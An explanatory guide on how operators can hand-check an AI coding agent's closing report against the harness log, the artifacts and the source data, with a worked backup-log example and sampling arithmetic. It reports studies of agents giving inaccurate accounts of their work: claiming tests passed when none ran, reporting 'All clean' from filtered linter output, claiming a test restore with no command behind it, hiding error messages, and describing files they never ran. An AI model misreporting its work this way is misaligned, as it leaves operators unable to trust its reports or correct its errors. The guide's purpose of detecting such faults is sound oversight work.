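# Checking an AI agent's technical claims by hand when the data set is small

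## What an AI agent leaves behind for a person to check

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. A person, called the operator, gives it a task such as cleaning a table of measurements or repairing a program. The agent then runs commands, reads and edits files, and ends with a message about what it did and found. The operator has to decide whether to accept the result. Many operators read the closing message and little else, but they could also compare it with the software's record of the run and with the data. If the data set is small enough, a person can check every item by hand instead of sampling or asking a second AI system. What this check can establish depends on which records the run leaves behind and who wrote them.

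### How an agent works through a task

The model cannot run anything by itself, so it relies on surrounding software called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the operator's request. The model replies with either a final message to the operator or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so the model has the result of each command before it chooses the next. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

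In Bolin's example, the operator asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and stores the printed text under the same identifier as the call, so anyone can later match the command to its output. The turn ends with the message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

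Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which documents another coding agent, gives a longer sequence of steps for a request to fix failing tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should). The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The order matters to anyone who checks the run later, because a test result from before the last edit applies to an earlier version of the code.

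### Four records and who writes them

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents and compared three records from each: the stated plan, the log of actions and the agent's report on itself. Artifacts, the objects that remain after the run, are a fourth record.

The model writes the stated plan, either as prose ("I'll read the config, then update the handler") or through a task-list tool that some harnesses provide. The plan is evidence of what the agent was going to do. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps, and how far they departed from the plan did not predict whether the developer later had to change the agent's code. A missing step therefore doesn't prove that the work is bad, and the plan is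 a poor checklist for judging the result.

The harness writes the action log, which records commands, tool calls and their outputs. Claude Code, for instance, saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the operator's machine. The harness stores the model's running commentary in the same file, but the commentary is still the agent's own account, so a reader has to separate it from the outputs. Outputs can mislead too, because a script that the agent wrote can print "validation complete" without validating anything, and the log will then contain that line as genuine output.

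The self-report is the agent's closing message, which the model writes from whatever is in its prompt at that moment. On a long run, the prompt may no longer contain the full history. Bolin and Anthropic both describe how the harness summarizes the conversation when it nears the model's input limit, so a statement about an early step may be based on a summary of that step.

Artifacts are things a person can open after the run, such as a table, a file, a plot or a patch (a set of changes to code). The agent's commands produce them, so they are no more independent of the agent than its self-report is, but they are the work itself, while the self-report only describes it. In *LEDGER*, a paper on a system for tracing an agent's claims back to evidence, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) had an agent clean a file of hourly air-quality readings and describe the typical daily pattern. The agent left a table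 of missing values, a table of means by hour, a plot and a short report, and a reviewer can check the report against the tables. The agent's first script had crashed because an optional software library was missing, so the agent patched the script and ran it again. Only the log records this, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the repair changed the analysis needs both the log and the artifacts.

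### Why the log is better evidence than the self-report

A language model can generate the sentence "I ran the tests" whether or not it ran any. A log entry for a test run appears because the harness executed a call. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the agent does not write the log, so a mistake in the agent's account of its actions does not carry over into the log. Comparing the two can therefore reveal such mistakes, which are common enough in real sessions to make the comparison worthwhile.

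Financial auditors use a similar ranking. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from internal sources only.

The analogy makes the log seem somewhat more trustworthy than it is, since the harness that writes it is hardly independent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, unintentionally lost material. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal, yet the record looks complete. A cryptographic seal does not solve this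 problem, because it shows only that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it. When Dai and colleagues made one harness write false records on 28 runs, its seal verified on all 28.

The log is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own report, though it isn't proof. That is a large gain for an operator who worries that the agent misdescribes its work. An operator who doesn't trust the harness will need a record from another source.

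### Action claims, outcome claims and three questions

Self-reports mix action claims, which are statements that the agent did something ("I ran the tests"), with outcome claims, which are statements about the resulting state ("All tests pass"). Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from self-reports, 62.7% were action claims, 32.0% were outcome claims, and the remaining 5.3% were denials, such as "I did not modify the config". Denials are awkward to check because confirming that a command never ran requires the whole log, while one matching entry is enough to confirm that a command ran.

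An operator most needs to check claims about outcomes, but these are the claims the log is least able to confirm directly. The log records actions and their outputs, so it can help check "all tests pass" only if some command ran the tests and captured the result. In one session from the same study, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log held twelve actions in which every command was a text search through the test files, and none had run a test. In another session, the agent reported posting a comment on a proposed code change, and the log held the one command that posts such a comment, so the claim could be confirmed in seconds.

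It helps to ask three questions about a claim and to keep the answers apart:

- Did the action happen?
- Does its output support the claim?
- Is the claim true of the world?

A person can use the log to check whether an action happened, subject to the gaps in logging described above, but has to read the output to judge whether it supports the claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give several cases where an agent did act but the action didn't support its report. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The files existed, but the directory listing showed ten. Another agent ran a linter, a program that looks for formatting errors and suspicious code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line gave the number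 of files and said that the linter had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the same line can appear alongside error messages, and a later run found a formatting error. A third agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that named an older version of the code. A person can find all three faults by reading the output and checking what it refers to, but will miss them by only confirming that a command ran.

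How much evidence a claim needs can be a matter of judgement. In one case from Yang and colleagues, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The researchers' automated detector flagged it for lack of a direct check. Either rule is defensible, and an operator does well to choose one before starting to check.

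A supported claim, meaning one backed by an action and its output in the log, can still be false. An agent working on a database had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered tables all received the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). Two tests of this property passed, and the agent reported all tasks complete. But when a table's keys already had a certain form, the code stopped before the step that restores the indexes. The tests did not establish what happens to such a table when its indexes are missing.

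When the data set is small, the operator can check an agent's claim directly. For the to-do list, the data set is a folder of ten files, so anyone can count them and see whether the claim is true without consulting the log. The operator can then use the log to find out how the error arose and what can be kept. In this case, the four new files were fine and only the number was wrong.

### What "small enough" means

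A full check covers every item in the data set or log. Whether a person can do one comes down to a product. If there are $n$ items, each takes $t$ minutes, and the operator has $T$ minutes to spend, then the check is feasible only when

$$n \times t \le T.$$

At one minute each, thirty rows take half an hour to check, but six hundred take ten hours, and few people will finish. An agent's log can also be short enough to read in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a median of 59 actions per session, so at thirty seconds an entry the median session takes about half an hour. But the time per entry varies a great deal, because one entry may be a command that outputs a single number and the next may have printed thousands of lines. Kim and colleagues note that review takes more work as a session grows more complex, as well as longer, because the reviewer has to work out which entries matter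 for which conclusion. A log that is bounded (a known start, end and scope, and few enough entries to read whole) and legible to its reader keeps down both the number of entries and the time each one takes.

The size also depends on what the operator counts as an item. The air-quality agent's summary has one row for each hour of the day, and a person can compare the twenty-four rows with the written report in a few minutes. That comparison doesn't show whether the means in the rows are correct. Each is the average of many readings from the source file, and if the script treated the file's code for a missing value as a real measurement, the means would be wrong but the table would look just as orderly.

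The operator needs both the time to check each item and the ability to judge it. Someone who reads no German cannot check thirty German translations, no matter how much time they have.

A small data set can still be hard to check. The check is easy when the items don't depend on each other, as when an agent copies thirty paper forms into a table of thirty rows. The operator compares each row with its form, and if all thirty match, the table is correct.

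Now take thirty lines of concurrent code, that is, code in which two or more sequences of instructions run during the same period. Suppose there are two sequences of fifteen steps, and the computer may interleave them in any way that keeps each sequence in its own order. The number of possible orders is

$$\binom{30}{15} = 155{,}117{,}520.$$

When two sequences of steps run at the same time, a fault may show up in only a few of the possible orders in which their steps can occur. If both sequences read a counter that stands at 7, add one and write back 8, one count is lost, even though every line is correct when read alone. The checker therefore has to judge the possible orders, and can't tell how many there are from the number of lines. Programmers can reason about such code without listing every order, but this takes training and can't be done just by reading the code from top to bottom.

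Ordinary code can cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added a filter to keep certain sessions out of a list. The recorded tests passed, but under one condition an earlier `return` (the instruction that ends a routine) skipped the step that specified what to remove, so the filter removed nothing. A reader who checked each new line separately would have found no error.

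### Approving before and checking after

A person can approve an agent's action before it runs and check the outputs and artifacts afterwards. For approval, the harness shows the operator a command and waits for a yes. The operator can judge whether the command is safe and sensible, but not whether its result supports any claim, because there is no output yet.

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this tends to lead to what its engineers call approval fatigue, where people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. Recent versions default to a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on a study by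 Anthropic, says experienced users also approve fewer single steps and let the agent run for longer, though they interrupt more often when something looks unusual. More of the human judgement then comes at the end, as in the pattern Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes for short tasks, where the agent returns a result and the user checks it.

Checking an agent's work afterwards cannot replace advance approval for actions that cannot be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so an operator can restore the old version after a bad edit, but these copies do not cover changes to remote databases or live services. Irreversible actions may be rare in everyday coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in their sessions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletion. An operator can reasonably insist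 on approving these in advance and check the rest at the end.

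## A worked check of a short log

In this invented example, a company backs up its computer systems every night, with one job per system. The backup software writes the results to a file called `backups.csv`, where each row holds a number, a job name, a status, a duration in minutes and a size in gigabytes. An operator asks an agent to review last night's results. The agent runs three commands and closes with this message:

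> All 24 backup jobs succeeded. The longest took 41 minutes, and together they total 1,820 GB. A test restore worked.

A test restore rebuilds a system from its backup on a spare machine to check whether the backup is usable. The harness recorded the log below. Each line starting with `$` is a command, and the lines under it are its output.

```
$ head -20 backups.csv
no,job,status,minutes,gb
1,web-01,OK,12,40
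2,web-02,OK,13,42
3,web-03,OK,12,41
4,mail,OK,38,150
5,wiki,OK,9,22
6,crm,OK,27,96
7,billing,OK,31,110
8,payroll,OK,14,35
9,hr-files,OK,18,60
10,legal,OK,16,52
11,sales,OK,22,78
12,design,OK,41,165
13,build,OK,25,88
14,git,OK,19,64
15,tickets,OK,11,30
16,chat,OK,17,55
17,phones,OK,6,12
18,maps,OK,29,104
19,survey,OK,8,18

$ grep -c OK backups.csv
24

$ awk -F, '{s += $5} END {print s}' backups.csv
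1820
```

`head -20` prints the first 20 lines of the file, and `grep -c OK` counts the lines that contain "OK". The `awk` command splits each line at the commas, adds up the fifth column (the sizes) and prints the total.

### From the claims to the commands

The operator starts by splitting the message into claims, because a sentence can be only partly right. The message contains four: all 24 jobs succeeded, the longest took 41 minutes, the sizes total 1,820 GB, and a test restore worked. The word "all" also implies that the company has only 24 backup jobs, which is easy to miss because the agent never states it separately.

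Next, the operator finds the command behind each claim. The claim of success comes from the `grep` count, and the size comes from the `awk` total. Only `head` printed durations, so the 41 minutes must come from its output. None of these commands supports the test restore, but the operator should read the whole log before concluding that nothing does.

The operator reads each command before its output, checking its scope (which data it covers), its filters (which lines it picks out) and any truncation (where it stops). If the agent claims 24 successes and `grep` returns 24, the match supports the claim only if the lines `grep` counted were successes.

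All three commands read `backups.csv`, so they cover only jobs that have a row in that file. The `awk` command adds up the fifth column of every line, including the header, where that column holds the text "gb". The header doesn't affect the total because `awk` converts text that it can't read as a number to zero, according to *Strings And Numbers*, part of the manual for GNU's version of `awk`. It also reads "25fix" as 25. A cell with "n/a" would therefore add nothing, and a cell with "1.2TB" would add 1.2 to a column of gigabytes, so the total could be wrong without any visible sign.

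The filter in `grep -c OK` is the serious problem. GNU's *General Output Control* defines `-c` as printing a count of matching lines instead of the lines themselves. A line matches if "OK" occurs anywhere in it, so a row with the status "NOT OK" is counted. The `-w` option, which restricts matches to whole words, would not help. `grep` treats only letters, digits and underscores as parts of a word, so the "OK" in "NOT OK" is a whole word. The agent could have searched for `',OK,'`, which matches only rows where "OK" fills the whole status column.

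`head -20` prints only the first 20 lines of the file. One is the header, which leaves 19 rows, but the count from `grep` shows that the file has at least 24 lines with a status. The operator can therefore tell from the log alone that the agent never saw the duration of at least five jobs. Without a number, `head` prints only the first ten lines, according to GNU's *head*.

### From the outputs to the rows

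The operator now reads the outputs. Among the 19 rows that `head` printed, the longest duration is 41 minutes, for the job `design`, and every status is "OK". The agent copied the figures correctly, so someone who compared the message only with the outputs would find no mistake in these three claims.

The operator then opens the file and reads the rows that `head` left out:

```
20,labs,OK,24,84
21,orders,NOT OK,2,0
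22,video,OK,58,310
23,stock,OK,26,92
24,press,OK,20,72
```

The `orders` job failed, and `video` took 58 minutes. Anyone who reads these rows will see both facts, but a spot check of six random rows would include row 21 only one time in four.

The total size is harder to judge by eye, so the operator recomputes it. Running the same `awk` command again would repeat any mistake in it, such as adding up the wrong column. It is better to take another route, for example by adding the sizes on a calculator in three groups of eight rows:

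$$536 + 592 + 692 = 1820.$$

The total of 1,820 GB is right. It is also the total for the 23 successful jobs, because the failed job has a size of 0. If `orders` had left a broken 30 GB file before it failed, the sum of the column would still be correct, but it would overstate how much usable backup the company has.

Last, the operator goes back to the test restore. None of the three commands opens or restores a backup. Claims like this occur in real sessions: Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of code pushed to a shared repository where the log ended at `git status`, which only displays the state of the files. The operator should record the restore as "no action in the log" rather than "false", because a colleague may have run a restore that the agent read about in its prompt. The operator should still treat the restore as not done until someone produces a record of it.

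| Claim | Command behind it | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 jobs succeeded | `grep -c OK` printed 24 | Row 21 is "NOT OK" | Supported by the log, but false |
| The longest took 41 minutes | `head -20` printed 19 of 24 rows | Row 22 took 58 minutes | Rests on truncated output, and false |
| The sizes total 1,820 GB | `awk` printed 1820 | A second calculation gives 1,820 | Right |
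| A test restore worked | None | Nothing to compare | No action behind it |

The `grep` command matched "NOT OK" as well as "OK", so the log arguably never supported the claim of success. A reader who knows `grep` well would reject the claim for that reason. Many operators don't know it that well and would see a relevant command and a matching number. They can find the error by reading the rows, which takes no knowledge of `grep`.

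### The job that has no row

So far the operator has compared the message with the log and the log with the file, but the file can be incomplete too. The company's backup schedule lists 25 jobs, and when the operator checks them against the file, one called `ledger` has no row. It never started, so the backup software recorded neither a success nor a failure. The operator could not have found the missing job by reading all 24 rows carefully or by running a command that reads only `backups.csv`.

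Schedulers can skip jobs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a scheduler that starts jobs such as backups at set times. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, the scheduler normally creates one job for each scheduled time, but in certain circumstances it may create two or none. It skips a job that has missed its starting deadline, if the administrator has set one. It also skips a job while the previous one is still running, if the administrator has forbidden overlaps. In an example from the documentation, a job is due every minute, but the controller that starts the jobs is down from 08:29 to 10:21. The job misses more than 100 starts, so the controller logs an error and does not start it.

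Since the scheduler can also create a job twice, the operator should compare job names as well as totals. A table with 25 rows would match a schedule of 25 jobs even if `mail` ran twice and `ledger` never ran. The job history can also mislead, because by default Kubernetes keeps only the last three successful jobs and the last failed one for each schedule. A single failure in the history may therefore be the latest of many.

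The schedule has to come from somewhere other than the results file. If the agent had built its list of expected jobs from `backups.csv`, the two lists would match and `ledger` would be missing from both.

### Traps in command logs

The example contains a loose filter and a truncated output. Several other faults are common in command logs, and some leave less evidence.

A pipeline can hide a failure. When a program ends, it returns a number called its exit status, where zero means success, and many harnesses use this number to decide whether a call failed. In a pipeline, the `|` sign passes the output of one command to the next. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, the exit status of the whole pipeline is that of its last command, unless someone has turned on an option called `pipefail`. Suppose an agent runs

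`cat backup.csv | head -5`

and the file name is wrong. `cat` fails, `head` succeeds in printing the first five lines of nothing, and the shell (the program that runs the commands) reports success.

An agent's log can show no error even when a test command ran no tests. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models fix bugs in a project whose instruction file gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one call to the old folder ran no tests, and the harness flagged none of these calls as errors because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`, which succeeded. With one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first such call always printed a message that the folder was missing and that no tests had run, so a person reading the output would have noticed a problem that scanning for error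 flags would miss. The result comes from one command in one project, so the rate may be very different elsewhere. The rest of the log is also worth reading after such an entry, because in 76 of the 78 runs that used the old folder, the agent later ran real tests.

An agent can also suppress the error message itself. Command-line programs send errors to a separate stream, and adding `2>/dev/null` to a command discards that stream. Claude Haiku 5.5, the other model that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested, hid the message about the missing folder this way in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path. `grep` has an option of its own, `-s`, which suppresses errors about missing or unreadable files. The command

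`grep -s "NOT OK" backup.csv`

prints nothing if no job failed, and it also prints nothing if the file doesn't exist. A reader who sees an empty output should ask what the command would have printed in the bad case. For some commands, an empty output is good news. The PostgreSQL database comes with a program for checking backups, and according to PostgreSQL's *pg_verifybackup*, its `--quiet` option makes it print nothing when a backup passes.

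A stale input file is harder to spot, because every command works and every figure is correct for the wrong night. Suppose yesterday's `backups.csv` is still in the folder, and the agent downloads today's with

`wget ADDRESS/backups.csv`

where `ADDRESS` stands for the company's server. According to GNU's *Wget 1.24.5*, the manual for this download program, the default is to keep the old file and save the new one as `backups.csv.1`. If the agent then reads `backups.csv`, it reviews yesterday's jobs. With the `-nc` option, `wget` refuses to download the newer copy at all. In the example, the table has no date column and the agent never listed the folder, so nothing in the log shows which night the rows describe. The operator has to look at the file's date.

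Test results also go out of date when an agent edits a program after testing it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, includes an example where GPT-5.6 Sol claimed that its final program produced the required reports for two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Time zones can move a job to the wrong day. In the notation that many schedulers use,

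`0 1 * * *`

means 1 a.m. every day. If nobody sets a time zone, Kubernetes uses the local one of the machine that runs its controller. If that machine is on UTC, the job starts at 8 p.m. the evening before in a New York winter, and an agent that picks out rows by New York date will assign it to the wrong night.

Units can mislead in both directions. In the sizes that its `head` command accepts, GNU distinguishes

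`1GB = 1000 × 1000 × 1000 bytes` from `1G = 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes`,

a difference of about 7%. A storage console that counts in the larger unit would show the 1,820 GB from the example as about 1,695. An operator might take the gap for missing data, though both figures describe the same files. The opposite mistake is to add up a column in which some rows use one unit and some the other, so that the arithmetic is right and the total is wrong.

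Finally, the harness may shorten an output even when the command doesn't. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that caps command output at 30,000 characters and keeps only the first 10,000 and the last 10,000 characters of anything longer. An agent that runs `cat` on a long file would miss the middle. A row in the example has about 20 characters, so a table like this one would need some 1,500 rows to reach the cap.

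### When to rerun a command

An operator who doubts a log entry may want to run the command again. This is safe for commands that only read, such as the three in the example, and it makes sense if the operator suspects that the record is incomplete or that the agent misquoted it. But a rerun only shows whether the command gives the same output twice. `grep -c OK` would print 24 every time. To find out whether the command was the right one, the operator has to change it or take another route. Here, `cat backups.csv` would print all the rows, and

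`grep -v ',OK,' backups.csv`

would print every line without a clean "OK", which in this file means the header and row 21.

The operator also learns little from a rerun if the data has changed since. If the backup software overwrites `backups.csv` each night, running the same command tomorrow will check different jobs. If someone runs the `orders` job again and it succeeds, `orders` now has a good backup, but the claim about last night is still false. Yang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared agents' disputed claims with the records of real sessions. They accepted a later check as evidence only if it concerned the same target, conditions and state. They left 56 of 395 claims undecided because the records did not establish the relevant state.

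Some commands are unsafe to repeat. Restoring a backup onto a live system replaces current data with old data, and running a backup job again may overwrite the last good copy. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to make their jobs idempotent because the scheduler sometimes starts a job twice. Running an idempotent job twice has the same effect as running it once. An operator who doesn't know whether a job is idempotent shouldn't rerun it just to check a report.

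A download can destroy evidence. With the `-O` option, GNU's `wget` immediately empties the existing file and then writes the new download into it, so if the connection fails, the operator has lost the table that the agent used. The `-c` option resumes an interrupted download, but if the file on the server has changed and grown in the meantime, `wget` fetches only the extra bytes and appends them to the old file, which leaves a garbled mixture of the two. It is best to copy the original file before running anything that could write to it.

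### How long the check takes and what it leaves open

At five seconds a row, the 24 rows take

$$24 \times 5\ \text{seconds} = 120\ \text{seconds},$$

or two minutes. Comparing the names with the 25 on the schedule takes about as long again at the same pace, and an operator who knows the commands can read the three log entries in another minute or two. An error that gets through can cost more than this. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, sorting out a false or unsupported claim after the user had challenged it took a median of 5.6 minutes and a mean of 12.7. Those figures cover the time in which the agent was responding or running commands, and leave out the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages.

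The check shows what the file and the schedule contain, but both could be wrong. The backup software fills in the status column itself and may record "OK" for a job that copied an empty folder. A system that nobody added to the schedule will be missing from both the schedule and the results, so comparing them won't reveal it.

The check also cannot show that a backup is usable. `pg_verifybackup` is much more thorough than reading a status column. It compares the files in a backup with a list that the database server made at the time of the backup, recomputes their checksums (short codes that change if the contents change) and confirms that the records needed for recovery are present and readable. The PostgreSQL 18.3 documentation still recommends that administrators perform test restores. A fault in the server could produce records with correct checksums but nonsensical contents, which the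 program would pass. The operator in the example would have to restore a backup to a spare machine and look at the data, and one successful restore would leave the other 22 backups untested.

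## How many errors full checks and spot checks can find

In the backup example, a spot check of six of the 24 rows would have had only a one in four chance of including the failed job. The same calculation works for a table of any size, and it shows that spot checks are much more effective on large tables than on small ones.

### The chance that a sample contains a faulty row

Suppose a table has $N$ rows, of which $D$ are faulty, and the operator picks $n$ different rows at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible sets of $n$ rows, all equally likely. A set without a faulty row consists entirely of good rows, and there are $\binom{N-D}{n}$ such sets. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty row is therefore

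$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

There are 134,596 ways to pick six rows out of 24. If one row is faulty, 100,947 of these samples leave it out, so the operator has a 25% chance of picking that row. If two rows are faulty, 74,613 samples leave out both, and the chance of picking at least one rises to 45%.

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of two faulty rows, the operator has to read 19 of the 24. If only one row is faulty, the operator has to read 23. At five seconds a row, stopping after 19 rows saves 25 seconds. On a table this small, a reliable spot check takes nearly as long as a full check, so the operator has little reason not to read every row.

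Now take a table of 24,000 rows in which 5% are faulty. A full check would take more than 33 hours at the same pace. But 59 random rows, which take about five minutes, contain at least one faulty row with 95% probability. When the table is much larger than the sample, each pick has about a 95% chance of being a good row, whatever was picked before, so

$$P \approx 1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95.$$

The calculation does not depend on the size of the table. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, likewise notes that the number of items in the population has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small. In one of its examples, an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a company's procedures and finds none in 60 items. The auditor may then conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low.

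Those 59 rows are very unlikely to include a rare error, though. If only one of the 24,000 rows is faulty, the chance of picking it is 59 in 24,000, or about 0.25%. A spot check of a large table can reveal a common fault, but an operator who cannot accept a single wrong row needs some way to check them all.

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the effort of examining all the data against the harm from a wrong conclusion. If these don't justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything, which the PCAOB says is seldom necessary. An operator with 24 rows will often lack that justification, because checking them all takes two minutes.

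### What a clean sample rules out

An operator who reads 59 random rows and finds no errors still can't be sure that the table has none, but a rule of thumb called the rule of three limits how many there could be. If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. They credit it to the statistician Hanley, who described it in 1983.

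The derivation is short. If each item is faulty with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ items are all good with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves this probability at 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 59 clean rows, the limit is about 5%. In a table of 24,000 rows, some 1,200 could still be faulty. The 5% is a limit and not an estimate: if the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty.

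Eypasch and colleagues give the approximation for samples larger than 30. It is still close at 20 (15% against an exact 14%) but poor at six (50% against an exact 39%). For six rows out of 24, it is better to count the possible samples directly. If eight of the 24 rows were faulty, a random sample of six would include none of them 5.9% of the time. With nine faulty rows, this falls to 3.7%. So at the 95% level, a clean spot check of six rows cannot rule out that a third of the table is wrong.

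The rule also assumes that the reader recognizes every fault and that the items are independent. Selecting items at random meets the independence assumption for a given table, even if a single bug caused all the faults. But it does not help an operator predict the agent's next table. If one script produced all 24 rows, they are closer to one trial of the agent than to 24.

Background knowledge can greatly change the limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which doctors inject to make X-ray images clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old contrast agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. When Winkler and colleagues included a plausible version of that knowledge in the calculation, the limit fell to 0.11%.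 An operator who has checked many similar tables has this kind of knowledge, unlike someone using an AI agent for the first time.

### When the reader looks at an error and misses it

A person can look at a faulty row and miss the error. The PCAOB counts this under "nonsampling risk", which remains even when an auditor examines every item (an amended version of its paragraph on this risk takes effect on December 15, 2026). The hit rate $h$ is the share of errors a reader notices among the faulty items they look at. Experiments have measured $h$ for several kinds of material, but an assumed value of 0.7 is enough to show how it changes the arithmetic.

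If two rows are faulty and the reader checks every row, the chance of missing both errors is $0.3^2$, or 9%. The chance of finding at least one is 91%, but the chance of finding both is $0.7^2$, or 49%. In the remaining 42% of cases, the reader finds exactly one error and may well correct it and accept the table, so finding one error is a reason to keep looking for others.

The table below gives the chances for 24 rows, with and without allowance for the hit rate.

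| Rows read | Sample contains a single faulty row | Sample contains at least one of two | Reader notices a single faulty row ($h = 0.7$) | Reader notices at least one of two ($h = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 45% | 18% | 32% |
| 12 | 50% | 76% | 35% | 58% |
| 19 | 79% | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 91% |

At this hit rate, a reader who goes through the table once cannot have a 95% chance of finding an error, even with a full check. The last column also assumes that missing one error doesn't make the reader more likely to miss the other, which is doubtful when both are of the same kind. For example, someone who doesn't know that a column mixes two units will probably miss every row in the wrong unit, and the 91% then falls towards 70%.

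### What a clean check is worth

How much should a clean check reassure the operator? That depends on how likely an error was beforehand, and on how likely the operator was to notice one. Suppose 30 of every 100 tables from an agent contain an error, and the operator would notice it 70% of the time. The operator then catches 21 of the bad tables and passes nine, along with the 70 good ones. Of the 79 tables that pass, nine are bad, which is about 11%. In general, if $q$ is the chance of an error before the check and $c$ is the chance that the operator would have noticed it, Bayes' rule gives

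$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{clean check}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}.$$

This assumes a good table always passes, which is reasonable if the operator can recheck a suspicious row before rejecting the table.

A full check that finds no error thus cuts the risk from 30% to 11%. A spot check of six of the 24 rows that finds no error cuts it only to 26%, because if the error is in a single row, the operator has just a $0.25 \times 0.7$, or 17.5%, chance of noticing it.

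A second full check would reduce the 11% to about 4% if the misses were independent. Misses are rarely independent when the same person reads the same rows in the same way, so it is better to have a colleague do the second check or to recompute the figures using a different method.

Both $q$ and $c$ are usually guesses, and a calculation like the one above needs the best estimates available, because deliberately pessimistic ones can mislead. Winkler and colleagues give an example. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% using their best estimate of the false-positive rate, but only 1.8% using the more pessimistic upper limit from the rule of three. An upper limit is still useful as a warning.

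### Which rows to pick, and when

The sampling formula holds only if the operator picks rows at random, for example with a random number generator. It holds however the faults are arranged. Suppose the 1,200 faulty rows in the large table form one block because the agent's script misread the dates of a single month. A random sample of 59 rows still has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An operator who instead reads 59 consecutive rows from a random starting point has only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the block, and one who reads the first 59 rows will find it only if it is at the top of the table.

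Choosing rows by judgement can work better than choosing them at random when the operator knows where errors are likely or would do the most harm. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually the items for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, and to sample from the rest. In the backup table, the operator might always read the rows for payroll and billing, and any job that failed the week before. If the total number of rows read stays the same, this leaves fewer for the random sample. An operator who chooses four rows by judgement and draws two at random from the other 20 has only a 10% chance of picking a single faulty row among those 20, compared with 25% if all six were random. The four chosen rows are also little help in estimating the error rate in the rest, because the operator chose them for being unusual.

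The operator should draw the sample after the agent has finished. Part of the reason is in the PCAOB's advice on testing a company's procedures, which is that the auditor's method should ideally be able to select items from the entire period under audit. If the operator draws the sample earlier, rows that the agent writes afterward can't be selected, and rows that the operator has already passed may change in a later step. Also, if the list of sampled rows is in the prompt or in a file that the agent can read, the agent may take more care with those rows, and the sample will make the table look more accurate than it is. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't draw the sample itself.

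A script treats similar rows alike, so an error found in the sample may also appear in rows outside it. The operator needs to find the cause and look for other affected rows, as well as have the agent correct the one in the sample. If the table is small, the operator should stop sampling at this point and read every row.

### From the report to the source, and from the source to the report

Even a full check can miss a whole class of errors if it starts from the wrong list. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who looks for the shipping document behind each recorded sale can find sales that never took place. To find shipments that were never recorded as sales, the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and look for each one among the recorded sales.

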